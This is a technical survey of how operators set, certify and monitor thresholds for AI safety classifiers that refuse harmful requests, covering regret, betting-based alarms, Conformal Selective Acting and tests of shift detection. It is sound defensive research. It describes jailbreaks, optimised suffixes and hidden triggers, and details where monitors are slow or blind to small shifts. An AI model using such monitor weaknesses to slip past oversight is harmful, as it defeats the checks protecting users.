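Reviewers also make mistakes, and when harm is rare, even a tiny error rate can produce more false reports of harm than true ones. Suppose reviewers mark one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, regardless of its score. If every request in a day is labelled, there are about 1,000 false reports of harm and 100 true ones. A threshold of 0.2 catches 95 of the true cases but only 40 of the false ones, so the recorded miss rate is 88% when the real one is 5%. A learner aiming for 5% on these labels would refuse about 95% of harmless traffic. Having a second reviewer confirm every report of harm would cut the false reports to about one a day, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent.

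### What regret measures when users react

Even perfect labels show only what another threshold would have done with the requests that arrived, not which requests would have arrived under that threshold. Ordinary regret evaluates every alternative on the same traffic, whereas policy regret accounts for how senders would have reacted to each one.

Extending the four-day example near the start shows how misleading this is. In the extended version, a day at a threshold of 0.5 leads to 300 harmful requests the next day, and a day at 0.2 leads to 100. The table gives long-run daily averages in thousands.

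| Strategy | Loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | 45 | 21 | 0 |
| Copy yesterday's best threshold | 47 | 3 | 2 |
| Random draw, 0.5 on 70% of days | 52 | 0 | 7 |
| Always 0.5 | 64 | 9 | 19 |

Keeping the threshold at 0.2 is the better fixed policy, but it has the highest ordinary regret in the table because it keeps harmful traffic low, and on that traffic a threshold of 0.5 would have a much lower loss. The random strategy has no ordinary regret because it attracts an average of 240 harmful requests a day, the level at which the two thresholds have equal loss. A learner such as Hedge, which draws its threshold independently each day and changes its probabilities slowly, would settle on this mixture. Its loss would then be higher than that of the naive rule that copies yesterday's best threshold.

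Arora and colleagues describe the general problem that a learner can achieve low ordinary regret either by reducing its own loss or by provoking reactions that make every alternative look just as bad.

The fixed-step rule's miss-rate guarantee means the same thing when users react to the threshold, because it doesn't compare the rule with a hypothetical alternative. But the target is a share of harmful requests, so the number of misses can rise even when the rule meets it. If a lenient threshold triples harmful requests from 100 to 300 a day, a 5% miss rate means 15 misses a day instead of five.

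### Why no algorithm can always have low policy regret

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Their adversary responds only to the learner's first choice. If that was the choice the learner was most likely to make, the loss is 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, the loss is 0 in every later round.

With ten thresholds, the learner's most likely first choice has a probability of at least 10%, so its expected policy regret is at least about a tenth of the number of rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round every threshold has the same loss. The real-world equivalent would be a permanent reputation formed at launch. No later choice of threshold could undo it, so an algorithm would have nothing useful to learn.

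Low policy regret becomes possible if users eventually forget. Arora and colleagues assume that today's loss depends only on today's choice and the previous *m* choices. Their remedy is batching. The learner keeps each threshold for τ rounds, where τ is greater than *m*, and updates once per batch using the average loss. Only the first *m* rounds of a batch can reflect reactions to an earlier threshold. If the original algorithm's regret is at most *R*(*J*) over *J* rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

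$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

When *R* grows like a square root, making τ proportional to *T*^{1/3} gives policy regret of order *T*^{2/3}.

The learner must use each threshold to measure its loss, because the logs contain only the traffic that the threshold in use drew. This makes learning slow. Suppose there are three thresholds, one choice a day, and reactions that last up to a week, with losses scaled so that the worst possible day has a loss of 1. With the bandit algorithm that Arora and colleagues use, the regret bound after one year exceeds the worst possible total loss. After ten years, with each threshold kept for about a month, the bound is still 68% of the worst possible total for that period.

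Batching also conflicts with the methods for shifting traffic, which work by changing the threshold quickly. An operator who keeps a threshold for a month to measure reactions will be slow to respond to a surge that the threshold didn't cause. Arora and colleagues extend their result to benchmarks that switch a limited number of times, but each switch can add a whole batch of losses to the bound.

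### When the two kinds of regret conflict

In the example with two thresholds, an operator could keep both kinds of regret low by switching thresholds every day. Because users react a day late, traffic would always be quiet when the lenient threshold was in use, and the average loss would be only 39,500. But *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves that in some settings no strategy can keep both kinds of regret low.

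Suppose an operator earns a reward of 0.5 for keeping the threshold the same as on the previous two days. Changing it after two equal days earns 0.8, because the change takes users by surprise. Any day that follows two different thresholds earns nothing. Never changing the threshold is the best long-run strategy, since every surprise leads to a day without reward. Yet it has ordinary regret of 0.3 a day, because on any single day a different threshold would have earned 0.8. An operator who changes the threshold every day has no ordinary regret and earns nothing after the second day. (The paper sets the reward for a surprise at 1. Changing every second day then earns as much as never changing, and has low regret of both kinds. The conflict appears for any value between 0.5 and 1.)

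The conflict disappears if the other side also learns gradually. The same paper shows that when two players in a repeated game both use low-regret algorithms, such as Hedge, whose choices depend only slightly on the last few rounds, both also have low policy regret. This is reassuring about users who adjust little by little to serve their own interests, but it doesn't cover a group that changes its behaviour all at once.

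### Stable thresholds and mild responses

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study whether repeated updating settles down when a model's predictions influence the data they are meant to predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data gives the same model back.

Their main condition for reaching a stable model is that the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. For squared error, this means the data must move by less than 0.1 when the model's setting moves by 0.1. If the data move half as far as the setting, each retraining halves the remaining distance to the stable point. For other losses, how far the data may move depends on how sharply curved and how smooth the loss is. Pinball loss consists of two straight lines, so it has none of the required curvature.

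Cutoffs can produce strong responses. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the setting is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher, so retraining on the latest data moves the setting back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. In the running example, too, neither threshold is stable, because 0.2 and 0.5 each draw traffic that favours the other.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) remove the condition on responses by allowing a mixture of models. They prove that if a deterministic learner has low regret, choosing at random among all the settings it has used is stable to within its average regret, however people respond. Gradient descent on pinball loss within a fixed range is one such learner. In the example that alternates forever, retraining on the whole history instead of only the latest data brings the setting close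 to ½, which is also the best setting.

A stable mixture need not be a good one. Stability means that no fixed threshold would have done better on the traffic the mixture drew, which is the same comparison used to measure ordinary regret. The random strategy in the earlier table is stable, yet its daily loss is 7,000 higher than that of always using 0.2. Farina and Perdomo's theorem is therefore a reason to expect that a low-regret learner won't end up retraining endlessly, but not that it will find the threshold with the lowest loss.

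Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, set the more modest goal of keeping the error rate below a target while the threshold itself changes the data. Their procedure starts at the safest setting, which for a refusal system means refusing everything, and relaxes it in steps. Before each step, it adds the error rate estimated from current data, an allowance for sampling error, and an allowance for reactions to the change, which grows with the size of the step. It relaxes the threshold only as far as it can while keeping this total within the target.

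Suppose the target miss rate is 5%, the estimated miss rate at a slightly higher threshold is 2%, and the sampling allowance is 1 percentage point. If the operator assumes that raising the threshold by 0.01 increases the miss rate by at most 0.5 percentage points through reactions alone, the next increase can be at most 0.04. With high probability, the miss rate then stays within the target at every threshold along the way.

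The weakness is that the procedure assumes a limit on how strongly users react, which Li and colleagues say the operator must estimate from knowledge of the problem. If users react more strongly, the guarantee no longer holds. The procedure also assumes that traffic depends only on the current threshold, so a change in traffic with an outside cause could invalidate the guarantee too. Each step also needs many labels. If the operator sets the sampling allowance with Hoeffding's inequality, one of the methods Li and colleagues suggest, an allowance of 1 point at 99% confidence takes about 26,500 labelled harmful requests, or nearly nine months of traffic in the running example. Li and colleagues tested the procedure on predictions of credit default, where a lender has a better chance of estimating how borrowers will respond than an operator has of estimating how people deliberately looking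 for gaps will respond.

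## What can be certified while the system is running?

While a system is running, an operator can certify that a threshold's expected miss rate is below a limit, with a small and known chance of ever being wrong. The certificate depends on the traffic it was based on, so it can go out of date. An alarm for breaches of the limit is more robust, because its guarantee against false alarms holds however the traffic changes. Both the certificate and the alarm work by betting, and a universal portfolio is a good way to choose the bets.

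### Four meanings of "at most 5%"

A promise to miss at most 5% of harmful requests can mean four things. The table's expected miss rate is the probability that the system will miss the next harmful request at its current settings.

| Promise | Meaning for a 5% limit | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | As requests accumulate, the share missed settles at 5% or less | Long runs of misses, offset by catches at other times |
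| Average over many deployments | The expected miss rate averages at most 5% across operators who each calibrate on their own sample | Nearly half of the operators are above 5% |
| One fixed time | With 95% probability, this operator's expected miss rate is at most 5% on a date fixed in advance | A breach on any other date |
| All times | With 95% probability, this operator's expected miss rate is at most 5% on every date | A 5% chance of a breach at some point |

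Rules that steer a threshold towards a target, including UP-OCP, guarantee a long-run average. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses the example of a hospital to explain why that may not be enough. Under the hospital's contract, at most 5% of the answers its AI system releases may be flagged by an automatic checker. A good quarterly average doesn't help the hospital if a cluster of failures in the first weeks has already breached the contract.

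Standard conformal calibration sets the threshold once, on a labelled sample, and its guarantee holds only on average over many deployments. With 500 labelled cases and a limit of 10%, a given operator has a 48% chance of exceeding the limit, according to Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*. A safety margin can make this much less likely. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a choice between control in expectation and control with high probability, and recommend the second when a single violation would be serious and the operator has enough labels.

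A margin designed for one sample size doesn't protect an operator who recalibrates as labels arrive. Hultberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the expected miss rate will then exceed the limit infinitely often. Their margin covers all sample sizes at once and shrinks a little more slowly, like √(ln ln *n* / *n*) for *n* labelled cases. Suppose the limit is 5% and the operator has 1,000 labelled harmful requests. By their formulas, the chosen threshold may miss at most 49 of them if the guarantee covers only the average over deployments, 31 if it must hold with 90% probability at one fixed sample size, and 26 if it must hold with 90% probability at all sample sizes at once. Most of the extra strictness comes from protecting a particular operator, and covering all sample sizes adds comparatively little. These formulas assume that requests are independent draws from one distribution,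 or that the operator knows exactly how the distribution has shifted.

### Betting against the limit

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build an alarm that needs no such assumption. A program bets against the claim that, at every harmful request, the expected miss rate given the past is at most a limit *m*. It starts with a wealth of 1. With $z_i$ equal to 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, its wealth after *t* harmful requests is

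$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-m)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i < \frac{1}{m}.$$

The program must choose each stake $\lambda_i$ before it sees the label. With a limit of 1% and a stake of about 1, a miss doubles the program's wealth and a catch reduces it by about 1%, so roughly 70 catches cancel the gain from one miss. If the claim is true, misses are rare enough that expected wealth never rises, whatever stakes the program chooses. A running wealth with this property is called an e-process.

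By Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that the program's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ if the claim is true. To see why, suppose the program stops betting as soon as it has 20. Its expected wealth is still at most 1, so the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An operator who sounds an alarm at 20 can therefore check the wealth as often as they like, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

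The guarantee holds under any shift in traffic, because the claim concerns each request given its own past. It also covers a threshold that moves, as long as the system sets it before each request arrives. An adaptive rule exceeds its target part of the time by design, so the operator should bet against a somewhat higher limit, such as 2% for a target of 1%. Changes in traffic that keep the miss rate within the limit don't violate the claim. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should ignore such benign shifts, because these shifts require no intervention.

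The stakes must never be negative, because a negative stake is a bet that the miss rate is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and the system misses only 0.1% of harmful requests. A program that bet this way would reach 20 after about 445 harmful requests and raise an alarm, even though the system meets the limit.

### Which labels the bets need

The labelled harmful requests must be a fair sample of all harmful requests, including those the system let through. If random audits check every request with the same probability, the program can treat each harmful request the audits find as one round. The alarm would never sound if the labels came only from refused requests, and it would sound almost immediately if they came only from user complaints.

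Operators may prefer to audit some requests more often than others, such as those scoring just below the threshold. The bets then need inverse-probability weighting. Khosravi and Huo apply the weight to the whole bet, so an unaudited request leaves the wealth unchanged. This suits a miss rate, because nobody knows which unaudited requests were harmful. The largest permitted stake shrinks with the lowest audit probability, which slows the program down.

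### How soon the alarm comes

The best stake depends on the true miss rate, which the program doesn't know. For a limit of 1%, the best stake is about 1 if the system misses 2% of harmful requests and about 4 if it misses 5%. The investor faced the same problem, and Orabona and Jun solve it with Cover and Ordentlich's universal portfolio. Their market has the same two assets as UP-OCP's, with *m* in place of the target, but the portfolio's wealth serves only as evidence and doesn't set the threshold.

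Low regret keeps the portfolio's wealth close to that of the best fixed bet. If the system has missed a share *p* of *t* harmful requests, the Kullback–Leibler calculation used for UP-OCP puts the portfolio's wealth at no less than about $e^{t\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|m)}/\sqrt{\pi t}$, where the square root is the cost of regret. The alarm has therefore sounded by the time that

$$t\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) \ \ge\ \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \tfrac12\ln(\pi t).$$

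For an observed miss rate of 2% and a limit of 1%,

$$\mathrm{KL}(0.02\,\|\,0.01) = 0.02\ln 2 + 0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx 0.00391.$$

With δ at 5%, ln(1/δ) is 3.00. At *t* = 1,875 the regret term is 4.34. The two add up to 7.34, and dividing that by 0.003914 gives about 1,875, so the alarm comes after roughly 1,900 labelled harmful requests. A program that knew the best stake from the start would have no regret term and would raise the alarm after 765.

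| Observed miss rate (limit 1%) | Harmful requests until alarm, universal portfolio | If the best stake were known |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7,300 | 2,700 |
| 2% | 1,900 | 765 |
| 3% | 510 | 230 |
| 5% | 150 | 73 |

In the running example, 1,900 harmful requests arrive in 19 days. If reviewers audit only 1% of traffic, they find about one harmful request a day, and the same alarm takes more than five years to trigger.

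Orabona and Jun let the portfolio bet in both directions because they test whether a miss rate equals an exact value. To test whether the rate exceeds a limit, the operator must remove the imaginary fund managers who bet that it is below the limit and give their starting money to the others. This doesn't delay the alarm, because when the observed rate is above the limit, every removed manager has lost money and the remaining ones are richer on average.

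Testing every possible miss rate at once gives a confidence sequence, an interval that the operator can update after each label. It consists of the rates that the bets have not yet ruled out, and with probability 1 − δ it contains the true rate at all times. If a system has missed 2% of 1,875 harmful requests, the interval at 95% confidence runs from 1.0% to 3.5%. An ordinary 95% interval, which is valid only if the operator checks once, runs from about 1.4% to 2.6%. Orabona and Jun calculate their interval from the best fixed bet's wealth and the regret bound, without running the portfolio. The interval assumes a constant miss rate, because a rate that drifts has no single true value for the interval to contain.

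### When the miss rate rises late

An alarm is slower if the miss rate rises after a long quiet period because, as Timans and colleagues point out, new evidence must first outweigh the earlier evidence in the system's favour. Suppose a system misses 0.5% of harmful requests for a year and 2% from then on. With a limit of 1%, the universal portfolio needs about 29,000 further harmful requests to raise the alarm, or nearly ten months, instead of 1,900. The delay arises because the method is insensitive to the order of results, which also made Cover's algorithm slow to follow a changing market.

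An operator can fix much of this by holding back part of the initial money for new portfolios that start later. If a new portfolio starts every day, with a share proportional to 1/*k*² on day *k*, the total wealth is still an e-process. The portfolio that starts when the miss rate rises, just after the first year, gets only about 1/220,000 of the money. It still raises the alarm within about 5,100 harmful requests, because the delay depends on the initial share only through its logarithm.

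Timans and colleagues use a simpler rule that stakes nothing while the average loss so far is below the limit, so a quiet period doesn't use up the program's wealth. They also try forgetting old observations, which speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely. In one test, they set a 10% limit on errors and fed an image classifier a growing share of pictures from an unfamiliar dataset. The running average of errors followed the true risk closely, but monitoring it caused too many false alarms. The betting method kept false alarms under control but reacted later. Results on satellite photographs taken over several years were similar.

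Betting methods can also monitor a single answer or conversation as it unfolds, but simpler methods may do just as well. Schirmer and colleagues compared an e-process monitor with a single threshold calibrated on past examples. On maths problems, the e-process caught more of the wrong answers but flagged them much later than the threshold, which flagged them about halfway through. Each method caught more harmful conversations on one of two datasets, and the threshold was again faster. The threshold's main assumption is that new data resemble the calibration data, which was true in all these tests.

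### Certifying a threshold

To certify a threshold, the operator reverses the bet. The program now bets on catches, against the claim that the expected miss rate is *m* or more, and high wealth is evidence that the threshold is safe. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove the system is safe, because the program may have too little evidence to trigger one.

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, run one such program for every candidate threshold. One use they suggest for the method, A-RCPS, is setting the cutoff of a language model's safety classifier. There, the system starts by refusing everything, then moves to the loosest threshold for which every stricter threshold's program has reached 1/δ. An unsafe threshold can come into use only if the program at the boundary between safe and unsafe thresholds reaches 1/δ by chance, which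 has a probability of at most δ. The method therefore needs no correction for the number of thresholds.

Certifying a threshold takes a lot of evidence. With a 1% limit on the miss rate, δ at 5% and a universal portfolio setting the bets, a threshold that misses nothing can be certified after about 680 harmful requests. A threshold that misses 0.5% needs about 5,100.

Xu and colleagues also work out which cases to label when labels are limited. Under their approximation, the best probability of checking a case is proportional to the standard deviation of its loss, so reviewers should concentrate on cases whose outcome is hardest to predict. In simulations and on ImageNet, with a 10% limit and labels for 30% of cases, this strategy brought the system closer to the best safe setting than the same number of random checks. Fewer than the permitted 5% of runs ever used an unsafe setting. The guarantee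 assumes that cases are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that relaxing the threshold never reduces the risk, which is always true of a miss rate.

### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo extend this approach to models that change during use. Their method, Conformal Selective Acting (CSA), selects which of a model's answers to release. Each answer has an uncertainty score, and an automatic verifier marks the answer as a pass or a failure.

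1. Give each of 15 candidate thresholds a program with a wealth of 1, and release nothing at first.
2. When an answer arrives, release it if its score is within the threshold in use.
3. Run the verifier on the answer even if the system withheld it. Every threshold that would have released the answer gains wealth after a pass and loses wealth after a failure.
4. Certify a threshold when its wealth reaches 300, which is 2 × 15/δ for δ = 10%. Use the most permissive certified threshold, and return to step 2.

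The limit α applies to the share of failures among released answers. Khosravi and Huo criticise A-RCPS for counting failures over all answers instead. In their simulation with a 10% limit, A-RCPS released failures in 4.2% of all rounds, but these made up 14.7% of the answers it released.

For rare harmful requests, however, the failure rate among released answers is a poor measure of safety. At a threshold of 0.5 in the running example, 20 of the 995,920 requests the system answers are harmful, or 0.002%. With no refusals, the rate would still be only 0.01%, so CSA with a 5% limit would eventually certify a threshold at which the system refuses nothing. To get a useful measure, an operator would have to treat each harmful request as a round and each miss as a failure. The objection to A-RCPS would then no longer apply, and the main difference between the two methods would be that CSA makes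 some allowance for drift.

CSA's guarantee holds for all times *T* at once, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If the system has released $N_T$ answers, with at least one release, their failure rate is at most

$$\alpha + \bar\nu_T + c_1\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln(eN_T+e)}{N_T}} + c_2\,\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln(eN_T+e)}{N_T}.$$

Here $\bar\nu_T$ is an allowance for drift that the operator chooses, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are unspecified constants in the theorem. The observed failure rate can therefore exceed α, especially early on. Even Hoeffding's simpler bound, for a single date at 90% confidence, would add 3.4 percentage points after 1,000 releases. In the hospital's case, the certificate could be valid even if the contract had been breached.

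The theorem also makes three assumptions.

- The model and its scores for each round are fixed before the verifier's result is known.
- More permissive thresholds fail at least as often as stricter ones.
- The most permissive safe threshold doesn't become stricter between restarts of the method, and the drift allowance is at least as large as any actual drift.

An operator can enforce the first assumption through the software. The third is an assumption about future traffic, and attackers can break it.

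Khosravi and Huo prove that CSA certifies thresholds at the best possible rate up to a constant factor, but that factor matters when the limit is small. Their rule stakes an amount proportional to the average margin so far. With a 20% limit, a threshold with no failures reaches a wealth of 300 after about 95 rounds. With a 1% limit, it takes about 56,000 rounds, because each success multiplies the wealth by only 1.0001. A universal portfolio would need about 970. In the running example, where each harmful request is a round, this would reduce the wait from a year and a half to ten days. The slow growth at small limits supports Orabona and Jun's earlier criticism of betting rules without a regret guarantee as "a step back".

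### Tests of Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo tested CSA on eight benchmarks, including medical, legal and financial questions, with six limits from 5% to 30% and ten runs of each combination. They report no violations in these 480 runs. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model failed 31.5% of the time. With a 20% limit, CSA released 39% of the model's answers, and 11.4% of those were failures. In 15 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and limit, CSA released nothing.

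These streams are a mild test. Each one repeats the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, so the traffic hardly changes. The count of violations also starts only after the first 500 releases, although the danger in the hospital example is an early cluster of failures. In a separate test on maths problems, with a model that kept training between rounds, the failure rate at one point reached 57.7% against a limit of 40%. Khosravi and Huo do not count this as a violation because the theorem's extra terms allow an excess of that size.

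The tests with shifting data used 16 difficult sequences made by rearranging two of the benchmarks, such as easy questions followed by hard ones. Each sequence was run ten times, and CSA again had no violations in the 160 streams. However, the detailed results show that it released nothing in nine of the 16 sequences, although the paper's abstract describes it as non-refusing in every setting. A system that releases nothing can't violate the limit, so only the other seven sequences show CSA controlling failures while in use. Adaptive conformal inference violated the limit in 135 of the 160 streams, which is unsurprising because its guarantee covers only the long-run average.

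In another test, the verifier audited a random 10% of answers instead of checking all of them. The first certificate took 705 rounds instead of 70, close to the tenfold delay predicted by the theory. Violations occurred in six of 20 runs, up from one in 20, even though the average final failure rate was lower.

### What drift does to an old certificate

A certificate is based on past traffic, and as Timans and colleagues note, it can cover future traffic only if the distribution stays the same. Suppose a threshold catches all 36,500 harmful requests in a year and earns a certificate for a 1% limit on its miss rate. Attackers then find a wording that raises the miss rate to 5%. By then, the program testing the threshold has accumulated so much wealth that it takes roughly 7,000 more harmful requests, or ten weeks of traffic, for that wealth to fall back below 20. During those weeks the system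 misses about 350 harmful requests, while the certified limit would allow 70.

The basic version of CSA never withdraws a certificate. A second version restarts on a fixed schedule, and each restart cancels all certificates and resets every program's wealth to 1. Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, or every 200 to 500 if the model changes quickly, and estimate that the system needs 100 to 400 rounds after each restart before it can release answers again. With a 1% limit on misses, the wait is much longer. Even a universal portfolio would need about 970 harmful requests to certify a threshold again, and the system would refuse all traffic for about ten days.

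A less demanding safeguard is to keep the certificate but run an alarm on the threshold in use, and withdraw the certificate if the alarm sounds. With a new portfolio starting every day, the alarm would detect the rise to 5% after about 460 harmful requests, of which the system would have missed 23. But withdrawing the certificate doesn't show which other threshold is safe. The operator needs fresh labels to certify a new one, and until then refusing every request is the only sure way to keep misses within the limit.

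## How have adaptive thresholds done in tests on safety classifiers?

Tests on safety classifiers show that shifts in traffic are easier to detect than to correct, and that a better classifier often helps more than a better rule for setting the threshold. Researchers have mostly tested approaches other than regret minimisation, such as recalibrating on newer traffic, watching for changes in the scores, reweighting old labels and handing decisions over to people.

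### Recalibrating on real traffic

The simplest way to adapt a threshold is to reset it using a more realistic sample. *Beyond AUROC* tested this with detectors that detect attacks mainly from a language model's internal signals. It first set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The same thresholds usually flagged far more than 5% of harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the language model.

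Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the share of harmless prompts flagged back to about 5%, but the detectors then usually caught fewer attacks. With a detector called GradSafe on the Mistral model, the average detection rate across 12 kinds of attack fell from 75% to 35%. The 75% was high partly because the detector was flagging 30% of real users' harmless prompts. Recalibration corrected the threshold but did not make the detector better at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

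Small changes in a threshold can also have large effects. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of one family of attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. So about 440 of the 500 attack prompts scored in the narrow range between those two thresholds. The dispersion condition limits this kind of clustering, which here occurred close to a threshold that an operator might use. The prompts shared one harmful request and differed mainly in their suffixes, which may explain why their scores were so similar.

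In other cases, moving the threshold is the right remedy. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for hidden triggers that measures how often a language model accepts text proposed by a faster model. The normal acceptance rate ranged from about 68% for summarising articles to 83% for maths problems, so a threshold set on one task could fail on another. But the average rate for inputs with a trigger was far below the normal range for every task, so the detector could work well with a threshold suited to the current traffic.

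### Detecting a shift without labels

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that looks only at risk scores and needs no labels. The tests covered two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two much larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

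- paraphrased harmful requests
- harmful requests in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful requests placed inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful requests with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier

The monitor stores the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference and compares them with the same number of recent scores. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of recent scores are, the KS statistic is at least 0.3. Leong set the alarm level so that only about 3% of 50 streams without a shift would have triggered it.

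Across 800 runs, the monitor correctly detected 86.8% of the shifts. With the shorter window, it took an average of 39.7 prompts to detect a shift. A detection counted as correct only if the monitor raised no alarm before the shift and no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so all the failures were false alarms.

Detection speed depended on the combination of classifier and shift. With DeBERTa, the monitor detected paraphrased requests after 28 prompts and optimised suffixes after 37. With ShieldGemma, it took 86 prompts to detect paraphrased requests and 28 to detect optimised suffixes. A monitor tuned on one classifier may therefore respond slowly on another.

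Between 2% and 9.5% of the streams without a shift produced a false alarm, depending on the classifier. These streams were only 500 prompts long. A service with a million requests a day handles 2,000 stretches of that length daily, and at the same rates, between 40 and 190 of them would contain a false alarm.

The shifts in these tests were also unusually easy to detect, because the traffic changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The long texts were an exception, because the software cut them to 1,000 characters and the classifier therefore received only harmless text from two-thirds of them. Leong acknowledges that the tests measure whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not whether it detects a fall in accuracy.

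In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the monitor detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of prompts were of the new kind. In the running example, a rise from 100 to 300 harmful requests per million changes which threshold is best, but it affects only 0.02% of traffic. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, took about 930 prompts to detect a change affecting 4% of prompts, which is still 200 times the share affected in the running example.

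Leong also tried a betting test like those used for certificates, but with bets on the average score instead of on misses. With the same 500 reference scores, the betting test needed an average of 35.7 prompts to raise an alarm, and the KS monitor needed 27.5. The betting test's guarantee against false alarms assumes that the normal average score is known exactly. In simulations, estimating it from 500 prompts raised the false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%, depending on the classifier.

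### False alarms on mixed traffic

Harmless traffic usually includes several kinds of request, such as coding questions and creative writing, whose typical scores differ. Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources and ran the monitor on them with DeBERTa. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

Creative writing caused most of the false alarms. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed these before the test, so unfiltered traffic might produce even more false alarms. CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run on mixed traffic but barely changed in another, and Leong did not resolve the contradiction.

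### Why reweighting old labels failed

After an alarm, the operator still has to work out where to set the new threshold. Leong's system is meant to adjust the threshold without new labels by reusing 300 old ones. It gives each request a set of possible labels, which can contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither, and abstains unless the set contains exactly one. The target is 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the sets include the true label. Without adjustment, coverage for Llama Guard fell from 89% to 17.5% when paraphrased harmful requests arrived.

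The adjustment gives more weight to old prompts that resemble the new ones. A second classifier measures the resemblance by learning to tell old prompts from new ones. Its input is each prompt's embedding, the list of numbers the safety classifier uses to represent the prompt. An old prompt that looks twice as likely to be new as old gets a weight of 2. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10 so that no single prompt could dominate.

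This failed for every classifier except DeBERTa. Each embedding contains between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and the second classifier had only a few hundred prompts to learn from, so it could separate old from new perfectly. Every old prompt then looked certain to be old and received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the old prompts were all weighted equally, the adjustment had almost no effect.

The usual check on the weights does not reveal this failure. That check is the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread and is low when a few examples dominate. Here it was at or near its maximum of 300, which would normally be reassuring.

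A control experiment with Text-Moderation showed how easily the second classifier can overfit. Leong randomly split prompts from a single source into two groups, so there was no real difference to learn. The classifier still sorted its training prompts with 94% accuracy, but did no better than chance on other prompts.

Leong partly fixes this by compressing each embedding before comparing prompts, using principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original numbers with a few combinations that preserve most of the variation. With 32 numbers per prompt, coverage on the public jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers the adjustment failed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 it failed for both. Leong measured this recovery only on the jailbreaks.

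Higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The adjustment raises coverage by making it easier for a label to enter the set, so more sets contain both labels, and the system abstains on those. Leong did not measure how often sets contained both labels.

Another problem, which compression can't fix, is that all the old labelled prompts in this test were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. Reweighting can correct for a change in the mix of requests, but reweighting harmless examples can't show how the classifier scores harmful ones, so an operator in this position needs fresh labels.

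### A fixed threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues provide the best evidence for keeping a fixed threshold. A second model scores the safety of an answer or conversation after each step, and their monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold that is the same at every step.

They use risk control to set the threshold on labelled examples. It chooses the most sensitive setting that keeps the false alarm rate within a limit. The basic version adds one imaginary false alarm as a precaution. With 99 safe examples and a limit of 5%, it allows four false alarms, because (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is 5%. A stricter version controls the false alarm rate with high probability instead of only on average.

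Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two sequential tests, which train a separate model for each step to judge the evidence so far. On maths problems, the sequential tests generally caught more wrong answers but flagged them later. One of them also exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on answers from a Mistral model. Its guarantee requires exact probabilities, but in practice it has to estimate them from data.

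The quality of the safety scores strongly affected the results. On FineHarm, a dataset of harmful exchanges, the scoring model had been trained for the task and the monitors caught nearly all the harmful cases. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where the scores came from Llama Guard, the monitors caught fewer than 80%. On Mistral's maths answers, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of the wrong answers when they used a dedicated scoring model, but about 50% when they used Mistral's own confidence in each word.

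Risk control can limit misses instead of false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on the maths problems and kept the miss rate at its target, although a low target meant many false alarms. They know of no other monitoring tool for language models with a guarantee on misses.

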